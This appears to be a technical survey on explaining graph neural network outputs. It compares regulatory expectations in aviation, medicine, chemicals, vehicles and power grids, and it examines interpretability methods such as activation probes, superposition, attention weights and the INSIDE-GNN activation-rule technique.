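EASA recognises that a long explanation takes attention away from the task, while a very short one may leave the user without enough understanding to act. It therefore recommends concise explanations in urgent situations and more detail when the workload is low. It also notes that users who trust the system may accept less detail. Designing on that basis is risky, because the people most likely to accept a wrong output would then have the least information to help them notice it.

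The timing of an explanation should depend on what the system is doing and how urgent the situation is. A system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear should alert the crew before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in explaining in real time, and the explanation can come afterwards.

Training also contributes to explainability, because users who have learned how a system works can often infer the reason for an output themselves. EASA calls this latent explainability. A controller could learn in the classroom, for example, that the sector network gives extra weight to aircraft that change level with many others close by. This global explanation, given months before the controller needs it, would make a very short message on the screen much easier to interpret.

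EXP-17, on validity, is the objective closest to faithfulness. It is one sentence long, and EASA doesn't suggest how to meet it, though it suggests ways to meet most of the other operational objectives. If controllers agreed with the explanations, that would show only that the explanations are plausible. An applicant would also need to test them on the model, for example by removing the aircraft an explanation marks to see whether the model's output changes.

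One research project has already had to interpret EXP-17. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) applies EASA's objectives to AI agents that control simulated traffic. The agents show their plans as explanations, which the simulator can display as the flight strips that controllers use. People assess the validity of these explanations when they assess how well the agents plan. An experienced controller can judge whether a plan is good, but checking whether it accurately describes the agent's intended actions would require comparing it with what the agent then does. The project's simulation logs should make this comparison possible.

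### How the level of automation changes the demands

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the human makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but the human oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority. The table gives EASA's examples and the explanation it expects the end user to need.

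| Level | Example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Analysing climb profiles to check a climb instruction for conflicts | Nothing beyond existing practice |
| 1B: help with decisions | Suggesting the best diversion or route | Enough to support the user's own decision |
| 2A: cooperation | Detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft | Enough to work with the system without taking up too much attention |
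| 2B: collaboration | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate towards a shared goal |
| 3A: human as safeguard | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override the system when necessary |
| 3B: no human | Fully autonomous control of a sector | None, because there is no end user |

The need for operational explanations grows as the system takes on more of the work, then disappears once no one is left to receive them. Engineers, authorities and investigators need explanations at every level of automation, and how much they need depends mainly on how critical the system is.

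The same GNN could fall under different levels. A display that showed the probability of sector overload would probably be Level 1A. If the system recommended splitting the sector between two controllers, it would be 1B, and if it could split the sector itself under a supervisor's oversight, it would be 2A. In practice, 1A and 1B may be hard to distinguish. A supervisor who always splits the sector when the display reads 0.90 is treating the number as a recommendation, even though Level 1A doesn't require anyone to explain it.

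Air traffic control also has less existing practice to draw on. For large aeroplanes, EASA has human-factors requirements for flight deck design, which it considers a valid starting point for Level 1 AI. The EU regulation on air traffic management has no such requirements for equipment, so EASA refers applicants to voluntary methods.

EASA limits how critical a function machine learning can perform, and good explanations do not exempt a system from those limits. Aviation functions have assurance levels that reflect how dangerous a failure would be. EASA says it will at first reject machine learning at the two most critical levels for aircraft functions and for air traffic software, and it sets a stricter limit for models trained without labelled data. It plans to revisit the limits as it gains experience. EASA also accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box",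 and its Concept Paper includes separate objectives for reducing the remaining risk.

### From guidance to rules in aviation

On 10 November 2025, EASA took its first step towards AI rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that the notice deals with Level 1 and Level 2 AI and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability and human oversight among the subjects of EASA's framework.

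The specifications are generic. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to link them to the existing regulations for each part of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic management. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September 2026, EASA had not issued this notice or responded to the comments on the first one, whose comment period closed in March. Until EASA does both, an air traffic GNN has draft objectives to meet but no binding aviation rule on explanation.

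EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge). According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the opening chapters of the proposed issue still separate operational explanations from those for developers, certifiers and investigators.

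For Level 3, the new draft describes two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. That person has not been following the situation, so the alert has to explain both what is happening and why the system needs help. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system replaces the human monitor. It would need signals it can check automatically, such as confidence values, rather than written explanations.

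Industry standards may eventually supply the methods that EASA leaves open. The main one is ED-324, a standard for certifying AI that the European body EUROCAE is developing with the American body SAE. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives its target date as December 2026.

### Medical devices and clinical decision support

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published a set of voluntary guiding principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles define transparency as how clearly a manufacturer communicates appropriate information about a device to the people who need it, including clinicians and patients. That information covers the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles even if it cannot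 explain how its GNN reaches an output.

US law is stricter about one group of products. Under a 2016 statute, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device and so avoids FDA regulation. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. It recommends giving the clinician:

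- the intended use, including the intended users and patients
- the medical information that the software needs as input
- a plain-language summary of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation
- relevant information about the particular patient, including missing or unusual data

Suppose a GNN trained on a graph of drugs and proteins recommends against giving a new drug to a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin. If the explanation is "the new drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down warfarin", the doctor can look up that mechanism and compare it with the patient's record. But if the network actually relied on something else, such as how often the two drugs appear together in the training data, the doctor would have checked a mechanism that the recommendation was not based on.

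Software that fails the condition can still be sold, but it may have to be sold as a regulated device. Some GNNs do not qualify for the exemption, however well their decisions are explained. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a GNN that diagnoses disease from brain scans cannot qualify. The FDA has also treated urgent decisions as unsuitable for the exemption, because a clinician who must act immediately has no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

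### Chemicals and drugs

Toxicologists have long used models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. The usual name is (quantitative) structure-activity relationship models, or (Q)SARs, and a GNN that predicts toxicity from a molecular graph is one of them. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed that a model for regulatory use should have:

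1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact effect that it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability, meaning the chemicals for which its predictions are valid
4. appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive power
5. a mechanistic interpretation, "if possible"

A mechanistic interpretation links the features that a model uses to the way a chemical causes harm. The OECD explained in its 2007 guidance that, under the fifth principle, developers should consider whether such a link might exist and document what they find. The principle is not meant to exclude models without a known mechanism.

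The principle is harder to apply to a GNN than to older models, which often use a few properties that chemists understand, such as how readily a substance dissolves in fat. A GNN learns its own features, so a developer has to look for a mechanism after training. If a network that predicts DNA damage keeps marking a nitro group attached to an aromatic ring, a chemist will find the explanation plausible, because enzymes can convert such groups into products that bind to DNA. The developer still has to test whether the explanation is faithful, for example by replacing the nitro group and running the network again.

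The OECD principles are for assessing models, and in 2023 the OECD added a framework for assessing individual predictions. An assessor using the framework checks whether the input was correct, the substance falls within the model's domain, the prediction is reliable and the result suits the regulatory purpose. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, accepts (Q)SAR results in place of some tests, without requiring a mechanism, if the model is scientifically valid, the substance is within the model's domain and the documentation is adequate.

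Drug regulators have a more specific procedure for impurities that might damage DNA. ICH M7, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, calls for predictions from two complementary (Q)SAR methods, one based on expert rules and one on statistics. A GNN could serve as the statistical method if it meets the OECD principles. When neither method finds a structural alert (a part of the molecule associated with DNA damage), the company can conclude without a laboratory test that the impurity is of no concern. An expert can review any prediction where warranted, including conflicting or inconclusive ones, and give reasons for the final conclusion.

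Under ICH M7, the explanation can directly affect the outcome. A company may treat an impurity with a structural alert as non-mutagenic if the drug itself contains the same alert in the same chemical surroundings and has tested negative. Suppose a GNN gives a positive prediction for an impurity, and the explanation method marks a group that the drug shares. The expert might then dismiss the prediction. If the network actually responded to a different group, found only in the impurity, the unfaithful explanation could help clear a dangerous substance. The expert can guard against this by testing the explanation on the model or by ordering a bacterial test of the impurity.

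### Road vehicles and functional safety

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for AI in road vehicles that supplements the industry's existing safety standards. It calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough for its role in the vehicle. Explainability, like robustness, is one of several properties that can support this argument. It mainly helps developers and assessors, for example to find out why a network that predicts the movements of nearby cars failed in a test. The specification does not prescribe an explanation method or require the car to explain its decisions to the driver, who would have little time to read an explanation during emergency braking.

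Functional safety is the broader discipline of ensuring that protective functions work when needed, such as stopping a machine when someone comes too close. Its general standard is IEC 61508, whose 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in all but the least demanding safety functions. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, discusses how AI could be used in functional safety and distinguishes technologies that engineers can assess fully with existing standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. It includes transparency and explainability among the relevant properties, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a specification, TS 22440, to build on it.

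Engineers can also reduce their dependence on explanations by limiting what the AI can do. If a simple conventional device cuts the power whenever a robot arm moves too fast, the safety argument can rest mainly on that device, and a GNN that plans the arm's movements needs much less explaining. This works only for dangers that a simple device can recognise, such as excessive speed. It does not work for avoiding pedestrians, because no simple rule can detect all of them.

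The law on AI in machinery is unsettled because the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly. Ståhl and Romani (2026) note in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules. They argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

### Power grids

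Grid regulators do not appear to have any rule on explaining an AI model's output. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the grid, but its cybersecurity standards were not written with self-learning AI in mind, according to HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a vendor's guide. In the EU, grid companies have only general law to follow, chiefly the AI Act.

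Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, reviewed nearly 800 papers on power systems and found that explainability featured in at most about 3% of the GNN papers from any year. They recommend that grid experts test whether explanations are useful in practice. They also see promise in counterfactual explanations for grid planning, where an engineer might ask which additional line would have prevented a predicted failure.

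Explaining GNN predictions about power grids is also technically difficult. Sadric and colleagues cite evidence that a GNN may need up to 13 rounds of message passing to capture long-range effects in a transmission grid, far more than the two to four layers of most successful GNNs. After 13 rounds, a prediction about one substation could depend on a large part of the grid, so excluding the parts too far away to affect the prediction would hardly narrow down the explanation.

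Grid engineers can often check a prediction with a conventional physics-based simulation, an alternative that many other users lack. One GNN in the review predicts whether a grid could survive the loss of any single component, up to 1,000 times faster than conventional optimisation. An operator could use the GNN to screen thousands of situations and simulate only those it flags. This would catch false alarms without any explanation. But it would miss dangerous situations that the GNN had wrongly classed as safe, and so would explaining only the warnings.

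### Comparing the sectors

The times in the table are typical of the work involved and do not come from the documents.

| Sector and document | Main audience | Time available | Form of explanation | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EASA section 3.2 | Engineers, authorities, investigators | Days to months | Explanations of the model or its outputs, with recorded data | Guidance; rules in preparation |
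| Aviation, EASA section 4.1 | Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers | Seconds to minutes, or later on request | Short reasons in operational terms | Guidance; rules in preparation |
| Medical devices, transparency principles | Clinicians, patients and others | Varies | Information on use and performance, with logic when available | Voluntary |
| Clinical decision support, FDA | Health professionals | Enough to review the basis | Plain-language basis for each recommendation | Legal condition for an exemption; guidance on how to meet it |
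| Chemicals, OECD principles | Regulatory assessors | Days or longer | Mechanism, if possible | Agreed principles; REACH sets its own conditions |
| Drug impurities, ICH M7 | Expert reviewers and drug regulators | Days or longer | Structural alerts and written reasons | Guideline that regulators expect companies to follow or justify departing from |
| Road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 | Developers and assessors | Weeks or longer | Evidence for the safety argument | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it |
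| Functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Safety engineers | Weeks or longer | No set form | Informative only |
| Power grids | Control-room engineers | Seconds to hours | No sector rule | General law only |

Toxicologists have more time than the other audiences, and they can also check explanations against published evidence. When an explanation method marks a nitro group on a ring, they can look up that motif in decades of published tests. Air traffic controllers have no comparable catalogue of aircraft arrangements that cause overload. If the method marks three aircraft, a controller can say whether the choice seems reasonable but has much less independent evidence to check it against. An applicant in aviation would therefore have to rely more on tests of the model itself.

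## Why activation readings are not yet explanations

An engineer who wants to test the model itself can start by recording its activations. They are exact, and anyone with the trained weights and the input can reproduce them. But activations alone do not explain a decision, even in the four-aircraft sector network, where both channels are hand-designed.

### The size of a reading is arbitrary

In the sector network, the second channel is 1 at aircraft C, and the final layer multiplies the pooled value of that channel by 0.74. Suppose an engineer multiplies the weights that produce the channel by ten and divides its outgoing weight by ten. The channel is now 10 at C, the pooled vector is (5, 10), and the score is 0.46 × 5 + 0.074 × 10 − 0.85 = 2.19, the same as before. Both versions give the same score for every input, so testing their predictions cannot distinguish them.

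This works because the channel uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Flat oceans* (2026) states the general rule that, for any positive $c$, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ does not change what the network computes. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) formally defines this as a neuron-wise rescaling symmetry. If the channel feeds another round of message passing, the engineer has to divide the weights on every route out of it, including those in the message function.

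The trick fails for GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, so *Flat oceans* uses GELU as a control. But even in a GELU network, a reading of 1 need not correspond to any particular quantity outside the network.

A rule such as "warn the controller when channel 2 exceeds 5" is therefore meaningful only for one particular set of weights. A higher reading in one channel than in another also means nothing. Rescaling does not change a reading's rank among past readings of the same channel, or the product of the reading and its outgoing weight, which is 0.74 in both versions of the sector network.

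### Different graphs can give identical readings

Suppose six aircraft are all climbing and none is about to leave the sector, so each has the features (1, 0). In one traffic picture they form a ring, with each aircraft close to the next one and the previous one. In another they form two separate groups of three, with all three aircraft in a group close to one another. Every aircraft has exactly two neighbours in both pictures. Under the sector network's update rule, this table describes every aircraft in either picture:

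| Round | Vector before | Sum from two neighbours | Vector after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (6, 4) | (9, 2) |
| 3 | (9, 2) | (18, 4) | (27, 14) |

Another update rule would give different numbers but the same tie, because identical nodes that receive identical messages stay identical after every round. Controllers would see the two pictures very differently, because they could hand each group of three to a different controller without separating any close pair, while any division of the ring would separate at least two close pairs.

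*Graph Kernel Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same pair of graphs as its standard example of where the Weisfeiler-Leman test fails. The test gives every node a colour, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours. If two graphs end up with the same count of each colour, the test cannot distinguish them. Bahi notes that if the test cannot distinguish two graphs, neither can a standard message-passing network. According to *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), such networks also cannot determine a graph's diameter, its number of cycles, or whether it contains a group of a given size in which every node is linked to every other.

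Exact ties between activations should be rare in real air traffic, because aircraft differ in altitude and speed. They are more likely in chemistry, because many atoms in a molecule are alike. For example, the carbon skeleton of decalin is two six-atom rings that share a bond, while the skeleton of bicyclopentyl is two five-atom rings joined by a bond. A network given only atom types and bonds computes the same set of activations for both.

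A network's node vectors may hold little information about structure even when the network can tell two graphs apart. *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?* (Nikolentzos, Chatzianastasis and Vazirgiannis, 2025) examined the structural information in the node vectors of four standard GNN models. Some models gave every node the same vector, and in others each node's vector reflected the walks that start at that node.

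Developers can break the ties by giving the network more information, such as the number of triangles each node belongs to. Bahi also lists random features, which make identical nodes distinguishable. But random features make the output harder to explain, because the activations then depend partly on the random draw.

### A reading does not show where it came from

After one round in the original sector example, A, B and D all have the vector (1, 0). For A and D, the 1 comes from their own change of level. B is flying level, and its 1 comes entirely from A. C has the highest readings in the sector, (2, 1), but it is also flying level, and both readings come from its neighbours. Colouring each aircraft by its activations would draw attention to C and away from A and D, the two aircraft that are changing level.

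The sources of a number become harder to separate with each round. After two rounds, A's first number is 4, of which three units come from A's own change of level and one from D's. But it would also be 4 if A were level and B and D were climbing.

A computation tree shows every route by which information reaches a node. The node is at the root, the node and its neighbours are on the next level, and so on. The tree limits what the node's vector can contain, but the vector is only a short summary of the tree. In GraphCast, the weather model behind NOAA's AI forecasting system, information passes through 16 layers on a mesh of 40,962 nodes, some of which have long-range connections. A node's vector in a late layer could depend on weather very far away.

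### Several features can share a channel

A trained network can also store several features in shared or overlapping directions of its hidden space, which is called superposition. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) believe their paper, *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, is the first systematic study of it in GNNs.

The test graphs contain cycles of three, four, five or six nodes, joined by short paths. The network must predict whether a graph contains both a triangle and a hexagon, and whether it contains both a square and a pentagon. Each node's only feature is its number of neighbours, so the network must detect the cycles from the connections. It can do this here, unlike with the plain ring, because one node in each cycle has extra links and can serve as a reference point.

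Pertl and colleagues trained three types of network, each with three layers of 16 channels, and repeated the training with 250 random seeds for each type. The types were:

- GCN, the graph convolutional network, which takes a fixed weighted sum over neighbours
- GIN, which adds up the neighbours' vectors and passes the result through a small neural network
- GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour

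They then looked for the direction in which each network stored each motif. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations, to detect whether a node belonged to a cycle of a given length. The probe's weights gave the direction. Sixteen channels easily have room for four directions at right angles to one another, yet in many runs at least two of the directions almost coincided. Their cosine was above 0.9 or below −0.9, so the two lines were less than 26 degrees apart.

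| Network | Pooling | Runs with at least one near-parallel pair | Runs with all pairs near-parallel | At least one near-parallel pair after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN | Max | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GAT | Mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT | Max | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |
| GIN | Mean | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN | Max | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |

The difference between 87.8% and 41.2% is mostly due to the type of network. Switching from GCN to GIN with mean pooling lowers the figure to 44.4%, whereas switching GCN to max pooling lowers it only to 78.8%. Pertl and colleagues suggest that GCN's averaging smooths different motifs into the same few directions. Max pooling discourages motifs from sharing a channel because it keeps only the largest value in each one, so if a triangle and a hexagon used the same channel, one would hide the other. After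 pooling, however, GIN and GAT had more near-parallel pairs with max pooling than with mean pooling.

The pairs that most often coincided were triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons. A strong activation in the "triangle" direction of such a network could easily come from a square.

The study also uses two general measures. The first, the superposition index, is the number of features $k$ divided by the number of dimensions that they effectively occupy:

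$$SI = \frac{k}{\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the matrix of feature directions, divided by the sum of all its singular values. Four directions at right angles to each other have an index of 1. If the triangle and square features share one direction, and the pentagon and hexagon features share another at right angles to it, the four features occupy two dimensions and the index is 2.

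The second measure, Welch-normalised overlap, rescales the average squared cosine between directions so that 0 is the lowest average possible in the dimensions used and 1 is the average expected from random directions. A score of 0 does not guarantee that features are separate. The two coinciding pairs above score exactly 0 because no arrangement of four directions in two dimensions has a lower average. The percentages of near-parallel pairs are therefore easier to interpret.

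Adding channels does not always reduce the overlap between features. In a second task, each graph was a chain of 20 nodes of up to 16 types, and the network had to report which types occurred on adjacent nodes. As Pertl and colleagues widened the last layer, overlap fell, rose at around 16 channels, and then fell again. In wide networks, the pooled vectors separated the 16 answers almost perfectly, but the node vectors often overlapped at least as much as random directions. Making the pooling closer to a maximum aligned features with individual channels.

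Pertl and colleagues' study, published in a 2026 workshop volume, used small networks and artificial graphs, and the researchers knew in advance which features to look for. Its percentages don't measure how often features overlap in other networks, such as one trained on real air traffic. Many of the networks whose features shared directions were also highly accurate, so superposition can make activations hard to interpret without harming predictions.

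In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) tried to detect tropical cyclones from single channels in the eighth layer of the weather model GraphCast. The best channel achieved an F1 score of 0.01. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cyclones found, and its maximum is 1. A combination of channels found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating overlapping features, scored 0.48.

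A single channel can sometimes be informative. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2022), Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues studied a three-layer network trained to recognise DNA-damaging molecules and found one channel that detected nitro groups and another that detected carbon rings. An engineer therefore has to check whether a channel has one meaning or several.

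### What a probe can read, the network may not use

A probe's success shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and another holds the sum of all three, which the output copies. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, these units hold 5, 4 and 9, and the output is 9. A probe could read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first unit, but setting that unit to 100 would leave the output at 9.

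In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes on trained language networks also recovered a property considerably better than chance, even when the property was random noise that could not help with the task.

In *Do graph neural network states contain graph properties?*, Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024) trained GNNs to recognise graphs that contain both a 3 × 3 grid and a house shape, and applied probes to them. Such graphs have five squares, whereas a grid alone has four and a house alone has one, so counting squares solves the task. The probes read the number of squares better than any other property. Their best scores had a correlation of 0.992 with the networks' accuracy, which makes it more likely that the networks used the count, although training could have improved both separately.

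The same inference is weaker on real molecules. In networks trained to predict the toxicity of 1,491 drug compounds, probes read the average number of bonds per atom best. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues take this as agreement with chemical knowledge, but a network that adds up messages from neighbours may well carry that information before training.

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, used linear probes on SynFlowNet, a graph-based network that designs molecules. The probes could read all eleven chemical properties tested, including size, polarity and drug-likeness. Probes on an untrained network of the same design, with random weights, did essentially as well on every property, and their score for drug-likeness was within 0.005 of the score for the trained network. The probes had therefore revealed information already present in the atom features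 and the wiring, not chemistry that the network had learned.

A S and colleagues could not test which properties SynFlowNet used when choosing molecules, because the trained weights no longer exist. An investigator of a safety-critical system could face the same problem if the operator kept only the recorded activations.

Testing whether a network uses a property requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by removing the property from the activations. In language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features that probes rely on have little influence on the model's behaviour, while a smaller set affects both the probe and the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary least-squares probes tend to pick directions that the network does not use, even when they predict the property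 well. It proposes tuning a probe according to how well changing the activations along the probe's direction produces the expected change in output. Both 2026 results come from models that process text or sequences, and the size of these effects could differ in GNNs.

### Attention weights

A graph attention network gives each neighbour of a node a weight, and the weights at each node add up to 1. The weights alone don't explain the result, because a neighbour's contribution is its weight multiplied by its message. A weight of 0.9 suggests that one neighbour almost determined the result, but that neighbour contributes nothing if its message is zero.

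Later layers can also reduce the effect of an early attention weight. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a two-layer network. An edge into the target node has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, but the node's own earlier vector has a weight of only 0.25 in the second, so that route contributes 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The same edge also has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer, which brings its total to 0.475. The usual method of averaging the edge's weights across layers would give 0.575.

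Shin and colleagues tested both methods by weakening one edge at a time and measuring the drop in the network's confidence. On Cora, a dataset of papers linked by citations, the averaged weights from a two-layer GAT correlated with the drop at only 0.18, compared with 0.85 for the corrected scores. In GATv2, a more flexible version of GAT, even the corrected scores correlated at 0.10, though they were good at identifying the edges whose weakening changed the predicted label. So attention weights can contribute to an explanation, but how much they contribute depends on how they are processed and on the type of network.

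In *Plugging Attention into Power Grids*, Campagne, Zehavi and colleagues (2025) trained a graph attention network to reproduce artificial signals they had created with known influences on one another. The learned attention weights did not resemble the true influences, and no obvious transformation connected the two. Control room operators who read such weights as a map of which regions affect which could be badly misled.

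### A correct reading may not help an operator

Even when an engineer has established exactly what a channel detects, an operator still needs to know how it affects the prediction. Xuanyuan and colleagues studied a network that classifies films as action or romance from graphs of who worked with whom. Two of its channels have nearly the same description but push the prediction in opposite directions. One responds to people with at most seven links and is a strong sign of action, while the other responds to people with at most five links and is a strong sign of romance. Other channels detected clear concepts but hardly affected the output.

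A description can also be accurate and influential without helping the reader decide what to do. "More of C's neighbours are changing level than are about to leave" correctly describes C's second channel, but a controller who reads it still does not know whether to delay a climb, split the sector or ignore the warning.

### What activations are good for

Developers can use activations to find faults because they have time to follow up a strange pattern and don't need it described in the terms operators use. In GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette found features that followed the layout of the model's internal mesh instead of the weather. It is still unclear whether these features harm the forecasts, but a developer would not have found them from forecast errors alone.

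Activations can also help reveal unfamiliar inputs, which EASA wants systems to detect. If a channel never exceeded 6 in training and now reads 16, the input is suspect, whatever the channel represents. The arbitrary scale doesn't matter because each reading is compared only with earlier readings from the same channel. Campagne and colleagues found that attention patterns grouped by season in a model of French electricity demand, and they suggest using such patterns to detect a change of conditions.

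This kind of monitor would fail to detect 15 aircraft crowded around another if all of them were flying level and none was about to leave. Every activation in the sector network would be zero, just as for one aircraft flying level alone, so the monitor still has to check the graph itself.

### From a reading to an explanation

To turn a reading into an explanation, an engineer has to add a name, a location in the input, proof that the network used the reading, and a connection to the user's decision. One example of a reading is the value of 1 in C's second channel.

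The name is "more neighbours changing level than about to leave". In this network it follows from the formula, but in a trained network it would be a hypothesis to test on many graphs. The location is A, whose change of level adds 1. D is both changing level and about to leave, so its two contributions cancel out.

Proving that a network uses a feature requires an intervention. Setting the channel to zero lowers the score from 2.19 to 1.45 and the probability of overload from 0.90 to 0.81, so the network did use it. Similarly, MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened or weakened the cyclone feature in GraphCast, and the predicted storms grew stronger or weaker. *MINAR* (2026) tests whether a GNN uses a given connection in its computation by estimating how much the output would change without it.

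The network would still predict an overload at a probability of 0.81, so this channel did not decide the outcome. A controller considering whether to split the sector would learn more from knowing that the probability falls to 0.30 if A and D both fly level.

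## Turning activations into named concepts and rules

In a trained network, an engineer has to work out from examples what the activations represent. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on many graphs and record every node's activations.
2. Look for patterns that recur, such as a group of channels that are often above zero at the same node.
3. Describe the nodes where a pattern occurs in terms that people already use, such as "carbon atom next to a nitrogen".
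4. Change the pattern inside the network, run the rest of the computation, and see whether the output changes as the description predicts.

Methods differ mainly in how they carry out steps 2 and 3, and several skip step 4. All are still research tools, even when the network studied is similar to one in use.

### INSIDE-GNN: channels that fire together

Because of superposition, a single channel may be a poor unit to study. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) looks for groups of channels instead. Its method, INSIDE-GNN, explains graph convolutional networks that sort graphs into two classes.

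The method begins with a binary activation matrix for one layer. The matrix has a row for every node of every graph and a column for every channel. An entry is 1 if the activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. Rescaling a ReLU channel does not change these entries, but the matrix also discards real differences in strength. In the sector network, the first channel is 2 at aircraft C and 1 at the others, but all four entries would be 1.

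An activation rule links a group of channels to a class, for example "channels 1 and 6 → class 1". A graph activates the rule if at least one of its nodes has all the listed channels on, regardless of the other channels. The class is the network's output rather than the correct answer, so the rules can also capture the network's mistakes.

A layer of 20 channels has more than a million possible groups, and INSIDE-GNN ranks them by how surprising and how short they are. Surprise depends on a background model, which gives a probability $p_{v,k}$ that channel $k$ is on at node $v$. At first this model knows only how many nodes turn on each channel and how many channels each node turns on. It assumes as little as possible about everything else. The information content of a rule $R$ is then

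$$IC(R) = \sum_{G} \max_{v} \left( -\sum_{k \in R} \log_2 p_{v,k} \right)$$

The outer sum covers the graphs of the class that activate the rule, and $v$ ranges over the nodes in each graph where all the rule's channels are on. Less likely patterns contribute more bits. The description length is $0.6$ times the number of channels, plus $1$, so longer rules need more information content to score as well. The method divides information content by description length for the graphs in the rule's class, then subtracts the same ratio for the other class. If one class has fewer graphs, its ratio gets a higher weight.

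### A worked example with four graphs

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues illustrate the score with four small graphs and a layer of six channels. The network puts the first two graphs in class 1 and the other two in class 0. Channels 1 and 6 are both on at nodes 1 and 3 of the first graph and at node 2 of the second, but they are never both on at the same node in the class 0 graphs. Nodes 1 and 3 of the first graph have equal probabilities, so either can represent that graph.

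| Graph | Node | Probability for channel 1 | Probability for channel 6 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.47 + 1.56 = 2.03 |
| Second | 2 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.01 + 1.09 = 1.10 |

The information content is 2.03 + 1.10 = 3.13 bits, and the description length is 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2. There is nothing to subtract for class 0, so the score is 3.13 / 2.2 = 1.42.

Neither channel scores as high alone. Channel 6 is on somewhere in all four graphs and is equally surprising in both classes, so it scores zero. Channel 1 is on only in class 1 graphs, but it scores only about 0.3 because the background model already predicts that it will be on at those nodes.

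After choosing a rule, the method sets the probabilities that the rule accounts for to 1. In the toy example, these are six entries, for two channels at three nodes. The same rule would now be worth zero bits, and rules that overlap with it lose value too, so the next search tends to find a different one. Each search builds rules one channel at a time and drops a partial rule as soon as no extension of it could beat the best rule so far. The method stops searching when it has enough rules or when the best score falls below 10. The toy rule would score less than that, but scores add up over graphs, and real datasets have hundreds or thousands of them.

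### Describing a rule by graph properties

A chemist or a controller cannot interpret "channels 1 and 6", so INSIDE-GNN collects the nodes that activate a rule and looks for a description that separates them from the rest. The description can use numbers, such as how many neighbours a node has or how many triangles it belongs to. It can also be a small subgraph that often occurs around these nodes, limited to the number of steps the layer can reach.

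A measure called weighted relative accuracy ranks the descriptions. If $n$ is the number of nodes, $n^+$ the number that activate the rule, $n_P$ the number that fit the description and $n_P^+$ the number that do both, then

$$WRAcc = \frac{n_P}{n}\left(\frac{n_P^+}{n_P} - \frac{n^+}{n}\right)$$

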